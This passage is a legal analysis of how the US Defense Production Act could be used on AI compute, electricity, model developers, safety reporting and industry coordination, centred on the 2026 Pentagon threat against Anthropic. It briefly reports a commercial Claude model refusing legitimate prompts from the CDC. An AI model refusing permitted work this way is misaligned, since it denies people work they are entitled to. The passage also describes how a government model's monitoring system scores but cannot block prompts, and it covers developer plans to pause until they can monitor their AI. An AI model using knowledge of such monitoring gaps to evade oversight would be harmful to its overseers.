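A 40% cut in chips makes the 60-day run 67% longer, because the time needed is the original time divided by the fraction of chips that remain (60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 days). If the set-aside began on day 31, half the work would already be done, and the same cut would stretch the whole run to 80 days. These figures assume that speed is proportional to the number of chips. In practice, the developer would also lose time reorganizing the run for a smaller cluster.

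The smaller customers use far fewer chips than the developer but could be worse off, because they lose everything if the provider protects its largest account. Under section 701(e) of the Act, in *Title VII — General Provisions*, when the president allocates a material, small businesses should get a fair share in proportion to what they normally receive, as far as practicable. In the example their normal share is 20%, or 6,000 of the remaining 30,000 chips. But this section also refers only to "material", so a provider might argue that it doesn't apply to rented computing time.

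A set-aside can also waste capacity, because it reserves chips for orders that haven't arrived yet. If defense programs use only 12,000 of the 20,000 reserved chips, the other 8,000 sit idle. At $3 per chip per hour, the provider would lose about $69 million in rent over 120 days. Commerce's allocation rules provide no payment for reserved capacity that goes unused.

Commerce could reduce the waste by letting the provider rent out the reserved chips on condition that customers give them up as soon as a priority order arrives. Commerce must explain in each allocation order how it affects ordinary contracts, so it could include this condition there. The arrangement would be more useful for short jobs that can stop and restart than for a large training run that needs a stable cluster.

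### Electricity

Officials can ration compute by restricting electricity, without issuing any order about chips, because a data centre that loses 40% of its power will also lose much of its computing capacity. The Energy Department has authority over electricity under the DPA's general allocation power and can also use two narrower laws.

The first is section 101(c) of the DPA, which Congress added in 1975. It lets the president allocate materials, equipment and services, or prioritize contracts for them, to maximize domestic energy supplies. He must find that the materials, equipment or services are scarce, critical and essential to producing, moving or conserving energy or to building energy facilities, and that the government can't reasonably achieve its aim without this power. Baker says the government used this section to direct energy sales during California's energy crisis of 2000–2001.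 Another provision keeps section 101(c) in force even if the rest of the Act lapses on 11 December.

Section 101(c) is better suited to increasing the supply of power than to dividing it among users. For example, the Energy Department could send scarce transformers or gas turbines to a public power plant ahead of a data centre that had ordered them for its own generators. It could also supply the data centre first if that would add more energy. The department's recent DPA work on energy has mostly involved subsidies, including up to $425 million for 13 coal plants. But Roll Call reports that a presidential determination behind some of this funding describes transformers and transmission lines as "essential to the national defense". Officials could cite that determination if they later wanted to allocate this equipment.

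The second law is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The energy secretary can use it during a war, or after determining that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or fuel, or another cause. The secretary can then order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity where it is needed, without notice or a hearing. The section doesn't require a link to national defense and has no expiration date. An order that conflicts with an environmental law can last no more than 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

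In May 2025 the Energy Department used this power to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closing date, and it later renewed the order. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorized the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. A data centre that switches to its own generators frees its usual share of grid power for homes and hospitals. It can keep computing until its fuel runs out, and until then the owner's costs are mostly fuel and wear on the generators.

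Section 202(c) would be harder to use to order a data centre to shut down, because it covers the generation and delivery of electricity but doesn't mention customers' consumption. The secretary might get a similar result by ordering a utility to deliver power to other customers first.

The Sable case could make the DPA more attractive than section 202(c) for keeping generators running. The pipeline order has no 90-day limit, and under Judge Wilson's ruling it overrides state environmental laws. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, the Energy Department could try to use a similar order to keep a power plant or a data centre's generators running for months despite state pollution limits.

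## Forcing a developer to make or change a model

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The Pentagon already had Claude but wanted to use it in two ways that Anthropic's terms prohibited, so a priority order for faster service would not have helped. The government dropped the threat without issuing an order, so no court has decided whether the DPA would have allowed one.

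### The threat against Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. Military customers had a looser usage policy than the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

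In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in his AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

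Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law on surveillance hasn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but said that current models weren't reliable enough to pick and attack targets without a human.

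The Pentagon objected that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably object to making that call during an attack.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any agency, or might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and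 the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

The DPA threat still stood at midday on the 27th, when Bloomberg Law published *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). At 3:47 p.m., within four days of the government's threat to make Anthropic sell to it, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which a federal court ruled unlawful in August. Neither man's post mentioned the DPA.

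The posts did contain one demand for service. Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the phase-out. Trump didn't say which law he would use. The demand made little difference, because Amodei had already offered to keep Claude available during a handover.

### What the Pentagon was demanding

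Accounts of the threat differ on what Anthropic would have had to do. The court describes a threat to make the company provide its service without the contractual usage restrictions. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe a threat to make it "redesign the safety architecture of its product", which sounds more like retraining the model. Grantham-Philips of the Associated Press wrote in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that the threat could mean either. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon probably wanted to change the contract terms, and the court's later account supports him.

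He argues that the legality of any such order depends on two questions:

- Does the Act let the government demand a product that a firm doesn't supply, or can it only claim and redirect what the firm already makes?
- Is the particular demand for an existing product or a new one?

If the Act covers new products, the Pentagon could demand a retrained model as well as an unrestricted contract. If it doesn't, the government has to show that it is asking for something Anthropic already sells.

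### Whether the Act covers products a firm doesn't supply

The government's case rests largely on the word "capable". Section 101(a) lets the president require anyone he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it, and a company can be capable of making something it has never sold. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken this broad view. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the Act to get General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators.

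Baker himself is sceptical. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, he writes that if Congress meant to make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Act imposes the duty to accept contracts "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress wanted to stop firms from avoiding the priority requirement by refusing government contracts. Title III also supports Baker's view, because Congress would have had less need to pay firms to create new supply if Title I already let the president order it.

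The Commerce Department's regulation partly supports the narrow view. Section 700.13(c) lets a firm reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Commerce can override this ground for refusal, so the regulation wouldn't protect Anthropic for long against a determined administration. But Commerce can't give itself more power than Congress gave the president, so Anthropic could still argue that the Act itself doesn't allow the order.

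Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any vast power the executive claims. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that the DPA is a law for directing the economy, so Congress plainly authorized some compulsion. Rozenshtein accepts that, but thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it gets from demanding priority access to existing products.

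In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, the senior Democrats on the Senate committee and subcommittee that released it, similarly said that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize industrial resources for emergencies and national security. A court would give little weight to what two senators said in 2026 about a law from 1950, though their opinion could matter when Congress next renews the Act.

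The narrow reading fits the text better, because the Act ties the duty to accept contracts to giving them priority. But courts are far from certain to adopt it, since the agencies have long acted on the broad reading and judges often defer to the president on national defense.

### The same model without the contractual limits

If the Act covers only existing products, the Pentagon could easily order faster access to Claude, since it would get the same model on the same terms. It would have a harder time ordering Claude without the two restrictions.

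The government would argue that Claude without the usage restrictions is the same product, and the facts in the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California support that argument. The court found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Removing the restrictions would have changed what the Pentagon was allowed to do without changing the model.

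Anthropic would say that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. A car-hire company could make a similar argument if the government demanded a car for a demolition derby. It could say that it has never rented cars for derbies, even though the car would be the same one it rents to tourists.

The regulation also lets a firm reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", which might help Anthropic. Anthropic could say that the two restrictions had been in force for as long as the Pentagon had used Claude. The government might reply that terms of sale cover things like price and delivery, not what a customer does with the product afterwards. It could add that Anthropic had given military customers a looser policy and then offered to loosen it further, so its terms weren't really "established".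 Commerce could override this ground for refusal too.

The Pentagon's other option is the allocation power. The president could try to make removing Anthropic's restrictions one of the "conditions" the Act lets him attach. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language arguably favours the government.

However, Commerce's own rules require it to spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers, and an order aimed at one developer would be hard to reconcile with that. Hegseth had also told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", which Anthropic's lawyers would certainly have cited in court.

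Experts were divided on who would win. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Joel Dodge, who had proposed using Title I to get chips for a public cloud, didn't expect the government to win. He told Grantham-Philips that such an order "seems very out of bounds under the text of the law", and that officials had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service.

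Neither man is generally hostile to using the Act for AI. Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, had listed it among the government's most promising existing powers for overseeing the technology. Their doubts about this use of the Act therefore deserve more weight than the same doubts from people who dislike it altogether.

### A retrained model

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model will keep refusing them even if its contract is changed to allow them. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

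If the Pentagon wanted Claude to help with something it had learned to refuse, the Pentagon might have to demand retraining, which looks much more like an order for a new product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's evidence that it can't update Claude the way companies update ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers then test before anyone uses it in operations.

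The government's best answer is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a "critical technology item", and it could argue that retraining fits this definition. The definition would help to show that the Act covers development work in general, but it doesn't settle whether a company must accept a kind of development work it doesn't offer.

The government might have a better argument based on Anthropic's own business. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, and Amodei wrote that his company was the first to provide such customers with custom models. The government could say that Anthropic already sells the service of adapting Claude to military needs, and that it only wants more of that service. Anthropic would reply that it has never sold a model adapted for mass surveillance or autonomous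 weapons, and that selling some adaptations doesn't mean it offers every adaptation a customer might want.

Some demands would require more than a new contract but less than a new model. Commercial Claude runs with separate safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene to stop it. Claude Gov has only a monitoring system, which scores prompts for risk but can't intervene. If an agency using commercial Claude demanded a version without the safeguards that intervene, the government could argue that Anthropic already supplies something close to it in Claude Gov. A developer that had never offered such a version would be in a stronger position to refuse.

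An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce. Title I excludes employment contracts, so the government could give Anthropic an order but couldn't use the Act to keep its researchers from resigning. If the company then delivered a poor model, a judge would have trouble telling whether the company had done its best.

### The Apple iPhone cases

In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones, in some cases by writing new software. It relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests because, in his view, the FBI wanted a power that "Congress chose not to confer".

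Rozenshtein thinks these are the closest cases to forced retraining, because in both the government wants a company to build something at odds with its own product. But he thinks the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic. The DPA gives the government power to direct production, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in court procedure.

The New York ruling is also a weaker precedent than the quotation suggests. The phone in that case ran an older operating system that Apple could already bypass, so Apple wouldn't have had to write new software. In California, a judge initially ordered Apple to write new software for a phone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, but the FBI found another way in and dropped its request before the court ruled on Apple's objections. No appeals court ever decided whether the government could make a company write software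 to defeat its own security.

Apple and Anthropic were also in different positions. Apple's only connection to the investigations was that it had made the phones, and it argued that a tool for breaking into one iPhone would endanger all the others. Anthropic was already a military supplier, and a retrained Claude could stay on classified networks, where it would pose less risk to other customers, although someone might steal it. The Apple cases show that judges can be uneasy about ordering a company to work against its own product, but they offer little guidance on what the DPA allows.

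### Whether forced retraining is compelled speech

The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people express views they reject. When Anthropic trains Claude, it decides what the model should say and what it should decline to help with. If those are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of what to print, an order to retrain Claude to stop objecting to mass surveillance would force the company to express values it opposes.

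Anthropic's best precedent would be *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized that a social media company can be exercising free speech when it uses algorithms to choose and arrange other people's posts. Anthropic could argue that if arranging posts is expression, then shaping what a model writes must be too.

The government could reply that several justices in the same case doubted how far that principle goes. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human is making an expressive choice when a company leaves the decisions to an AI system. The Pentagon would also be using the model inside its own networks, where nobody would mistake its output for Anthropic's opinion. And a model that picks out targets from drone footage isn't obviously expressing an opinion.

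The answer might therefore depend on what the model is used for. Anthropic would have a stronger case if the government wanted Claude to write essays defending surveillance than if it wanted Claude to match faces to names. The company would also have a stronger case against retraining than against an order to drop contract terms, because dropping the terms wouldn't change the model's output.

The August ruling for Anthropic didn't settle whether training a model counts as speech. The court relied on the First Amendment, but it found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public, which is a separate issue.

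### How a threat works without an order

The government doesn't need a strong legal case to get its way. Baker wrote that having a power available can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". Rozenshtein applied this to Anthropic, arguing that Hegseth didn't have to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

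A company under threat has to decide what to do before any judge has ruled. If it defies a formal order and loses in court, its executives could go to prison. If it complies under protest, the Pentagon gets what it wants while the case continues. Customers and investors may get nervous in the meantime. Even a company that expects to win might decide that complying would do it less harm than fighting.

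There were several reasons to expect Anthropic to give in. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. According to Anthropic's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*, Pentagon officials told the press that the 24 February meeting was meant to intimidate the company. That is one side's account in a lawsuit, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, drew a similar conclusion. It doubted that the administration believed either of its two contradictory claims about Anthropic and called the threats "a negotiating tactic".

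The tactic failed. Before the deadline, *Anthropic and the Department of War*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reported prediction-market odds of 23% that the government would use the DPA and 14% that Anthropic would comply. Anthropic had said publicly that the two restrictions were a matter of conscience, so backing down would have been embarrassing. It could also afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million to a company valued at $380 billion. A smaller company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its revenue would probably have found it much harder to refuse.

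Threats also avoid most of the Act's checks. An official can warn a company in a meeting without the rating, delivery date and signature that a formal priority order needs. If the company gives in, there is no order for it to challenge in court, and Congress may never hear about the warning. Formal orders therefore don't fully show how much influence the Act gives the government over AI companies.

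The threat later counted against the government in court. When it defended the supply-chain designation, the judge cited Hegseth's DPA proposal as a reason to doubt that officials really saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

In June Trump tried to address the underlying problem mainly through purchasing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with limited exceptions. Agencies that get these terms before buying a model will have less need to force changes afterwards. The memorandum doesn't mention the DPA, though "other means" is vague enough to include it.

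### The reported plan to put pressure on Nvidia

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair. The Washington Post reported that month, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Pentagon leaders, including Hegseth and his deputy Steve Feinberg, had discussed whether threatening to use the DPA could push Nvidia's board into taking him back. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

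A Pentagon official denied this in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026), saying that the discussions "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael had made no such proposal. Nobody has published a document that would settle the matter. Even if the discussions took place, they may have had no effect, because the administration was also pressing Nvidia in other ways. Trump said he had "convinced" the board himself, and Vice President JD Vance reportedly helped assure the directors that the administration didn't see Huang as a security threat.

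The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the Act gives the president no power to make personnel changes at a private company. Any pressure would have had to come from another power in the Act. An unnamed administration official told the Post that the government could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which would cut into its profits.

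That threat was weaker than it sounded, because the usual limits on priority orders would apply, including the duty to pay Nvidia's normal prices. The company would lose money mainly if the Pentagon wanted less profitable products, or if commercial customers tired of waiting and bought elsewhere. The board could also ask a court to throw out an order if it could show that the real purpose was to bring Huang back, since choosing a chief executive doesn't fall under the Act's definition of national defense.

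## Demanding information and letting rivals coordinate

Section 705 of the DPA lets the president demand information from companies without buying anything. Section 708 lets him protect competitors from antitrust law while they plan together under government supervision. The Biden administration used section 705 on AI developers in 2024. Some developers now want something like section 708's protection so they can discuss slowing down without breaking the law.

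### Who has to answer

Section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, applies to "any person", which includes a cloud company, a university laboratory or a single engineer. The president can require reports, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony, and inspect records, premises and property if he considers the information necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act. He doesn't have to declare an emergency. Since 2003 the section has also expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

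Before an inquiry starts, a competent official must define its scope and purpose. The government must also be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer that had given the same test results to another agency could use this second requirement to object.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to answer, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as disobeying a priority order. Contempt would probably worry a large AI company more than the $10,000 fine, because a judge can keep adding penalties until the company complies.

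A company can ask the government to keep its answers confidential. Officials then can't publish or disclose them unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense, and an official who willfully breaks this rule can go to prison. But the section doesn't say whether one agency may pass the answers to another. In 1992 Congress removed a paragraph that had expressly barred most sharing of old price-control records between agencies, so the government could argue that the current text allows sharing. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs many of its industry surveys at the Pentagon's request, so a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon can't be sure that Commerce will keep its answers from the Pentagon.

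If the DPA lapses on 11 December, this power might not end immediately. The sunset clause covers section 705, but the section's text lets the president use it for two years after the Act stops being in effect. The government could rely on that text to continue an inquiry, and a company could reply that the two-year extension expires with the rest of the section.

### What the 2023 order asked of AI developers

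In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed Commerce to use the DPA to collect information about "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

Developers had to report three main things:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them
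- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities

The order required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, but it didn't require anyone to hand over a copy of model weights.

On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required reports every quarter. It set these thresholds:

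| Activity | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10²⁶ computational operations in a training run |
| Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster | Network speed above 300 gigabits per second, and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations, handled in a separate survey |

A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the second threshold if each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at a precision commonly used for training. At its theoretical maximum speed, the cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40% of the maximum, the same work would take about 29 days.

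Companies would have had to notify BIS of any activity above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them and seven more for any clarification. A company that had filed a notification but had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

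President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS hadn't finalized the rule, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory. The revocation didn't change section 705, and BIS continues to survey other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 organizations on what was holding back 3D printing in defense manufacturing. A president who wanted to know more about AI developers could start with a similar survey.

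### Whether this was regulation under an emergency label

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objected that the administration was using an emergency law to regulate AI. Congress hadn't voted to make developers report their safety tests, and the country wasn't at war or short of AI models. Grabow complains more broadly that the Act is "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties have used.

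The best reply is that Section 705 of the statute doesn't require an emergency and expressly allows the president to demand reports and study what industry can do for defense. BIS argued that military manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software. To rely on these models, the government needed to know who could supply them, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could tamper with them. The rule also didn't require developers to get permission before training a model or to change the model.

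This reply justifies some of the questions better than others. How a developer protects a model from hackers is clearly relevant if the military might use the model. Whether a model could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon has more to do with public safety. BIS said the answers would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter these dangers, which is a somewhat weak justification. It could have argued more simply that the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security.

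The proposed rule also said that BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define an inquiry's scope before it starts, and a company could have challenged a question that went far beyond the list.

The Act's text supports most of what the administration did. The critics have a stronger case against how it was done. One president created a lasting reporting system without a vote in Congress, and the next abolished the order behind it in a day. The order also set a precedent for using the Act on AI developers, which may have made later threats easier.

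### How the computing threshold aged

In 2024 BIS said the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the threshold to cover more companies as the technology advanced. But developers also learned to train better models without much more computing power.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These models included some of the most capable available when they came out. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". The post also notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions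 and carry out tasks. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

If the Biden rule had been in force, most of these models wouldn't have triggered a report on their own. Anthropic now thinks 10²⁶ is too high, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. It had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

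McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He can't see his rivals' training data, and the claim makes his company look good. Still, companies don't often ask for a rule they expect to burden them more than their competitors.

The proposed rule might have applied to Anthropic in other ways. A single training run above 10²⁶ operations or the acquisition of a large enough cluster would have required a notification. BIS could then have asked about all of the company's dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined by their size and abilities rather than by the computing power used to train them. A developer that rented its chips might have argued that it had never acquired or come into possession of a cluster. In that case the cloud company would have had to report the cluster, but it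 might have known little about the models its customer was training.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would only help for a while. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, training a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027, which is below even the lower threshold.

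Computing power still has one big advantage as a trigger, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. A sensible law could use computing power to decide who has to answer questions, and test results to decide whether the government may do anything more. Officials would also need to be able to lower the computing threshold quickly. The 2023 order allowed for this by telling Commerce to update its thresholds.

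A threshold that officials can change at will doesn't restrain them much. That would matter a lot more if crossing it let the government stop a training run than when the worst result is extra paperwork.

### How competitors get permission to coordinate

Companies that agree with their rivals to limit production can face lawsuits and criminal charges under antitrust law. Section 708 gives them a defence if the government starts the process and approves the agreement. The main steps are:

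1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. He can hand the job to an official in a Senate-confirmed post. That official must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, at least ten days before talking to companies. The attorney general must approve the talks.
3. The official chairs meetings to draft the agreement. Representatives of the attorney general and the FTC attend, and someone keeps a full transcript.
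4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress.
5. The attorney general finds in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition, and no approach without an agreement, could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

The agency also needs published rules for the process. The attorney general can block an agreement at step two or step five, while the FTC can only advise and monitor. The public can attend meetings unless the official closes them for reasons such as secrecy.

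An agreement lasts five years and can be renewed. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry it out. The attorney general or the official in charge can end the agreement at any time, and the companies lose protection for anything they do afterwards.

The FTC calls this a "limited antitrust exemption". To use it as a defence, a company that is sued must prove that it followed the rules, that its actions fell within the approved agreement, and that the government actively supervised it. It loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. The defence also applies to claims under similar state laws, but not foreign ones.

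Section 708 can also excuse a company for breaking a contract if the main cause was something it did under the voluntary agreement during an emergency. The company must still do what it can to limit the customer's losses.

The official can skip the ten-day consultation and publish the required notices later if an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure" and the president personally determines that an agreement is needed. The attorney general still has to approve the talks. A cyberattack that disabled part of the power grid would probably qualify as such an event, whether or not the attackers used AI.

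### The pandemic agreement and the Pentagon's plans

President Trump delegated section 708 authority for the COVID-19 response to the health and homeland security secretaries on 27 March 2020. FEMA then drew up an agreement on making and distributing critical healthcare resources. The agreement took effect on 17 August and was due to last five years.

The agreement set a general framework, and FEMA worked out the details in separate plans of action. The first, on protective equipment, came in December. Later plans covered drugs, test kits, medical devices and medical gases. The plans let manufacturers and distributors discuss shortages with the government and coordinate supplies, with special controls on commercially sensitive information.

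The agreement took almost five months, and the first plan took more than eight. FEMA had restricted mask exports in April, so forcing companies to keep supplies in the country was much quicker than letting them coordinate voluntarily. A similar delay would be a serious problem for AI companies wanting to respond together to a new danger, because they might release several new models before the government approved a plan.

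The Pentagon now wants to use section 708 for munitions under the June 2026 Federal Register memorandum, which keeps the usual consultation and approval requirements. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary who oversees defense industry policy, said he had been pushing for this for nine months. Roque (2026) reports in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* that Cadenazzi wants suppliers to be able to "communicate and work together, essentially collude" to solve supply problems.

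"Collude" was a poor word choice, because a company loses its protection if it goes beyond what the government has approved. The plan has nothing to do with AI, but it shows that the current administration is willing to use section 708 when it wants companies to produce more.

### Whether AI companies could agree to slow down

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety with each other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

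A company can usually slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, but agreeing with competitors to slow down is legally risky. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that falls near the boundary between the two. Each developer would individually adopt "common limits", based partly on how well its models predict text before later training. It would commit not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in using text prediction as a measure but wants to work with other developers on shared measures. If companies adopt the same limits after discussing them in public, a plaintiff could argue that they have made an agreement.

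Section 708 could solve this problem for future talks. It gives companies a defence against private lawsuits as well as prosecution, whereas a Justice Department promise not to prosecute wouldn't stop customers from suing. The section wouldn't help the four companies defend what they had already said on their own initiative, because it only covers agreements that the president initiates.

Some safety measures would fit section 708 fairly easily. Developers could share information about attempts to steal their model weights, or test each other's models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Both clearly relate to national defense, and neither requires the companies to produce less.

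An agreement to slow AI development is harder to justify under section 708. Before 2009, the section covered agreements for preparedness programs and for expanding production and supply beyond essential civilian needs, and a slowdown would have been very difficult to justify under that wording. In 2009, Congress replaced that wording with "to help provide for the national defense", which doesn't require companies to produce more. The section's heading still refers to expanding production, but a court would normally give more weight to the text.

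The president could therefore find that models able to attack critical networks may threaten national defense, and that developers need time to secure them. The attorney general would have a harder job, because an agreement to hold back a product is one of the things antitrust law is most clearly meant to prevent. The attorney general would have to explain why joint testing or shared security information wouldn't be enough. A six-month pause on one type of training, with a specific safety test for ending it, would be much easier to defend than an open-ended promise to go slower.

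Even an approved agreement would be voluntary, so a developer could refuse to join. Foreign developers could also continue their work. The president would have to want a slowdown, and a slowdown could conflict with the military's wish for better models.

Section 705 could help developers decide how fast to move without an agreement among them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic voluntarily reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The Commerce Department could demand the same figures from every American developer and publish only the combined results. Each company could then see how fast the industry was moving without sharing secrets with rivals, but it would still have to decide for itself whether to slow down.

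## Stopping AI activity and shutting out a supplier

No US emergency law clearly lets the government halt an American company's training run because the model might be dangerous. Officials could try three laws that Congress wrote to deal with foreign threats, wartime communications and industrial shortages, but none fits well. In 2026 the Pentagon took a different approach with Anthropic, shutting it out of the military's supply chain, and two federal courts disagreed about whether that was lawful.

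### Using sanctions law against a developer

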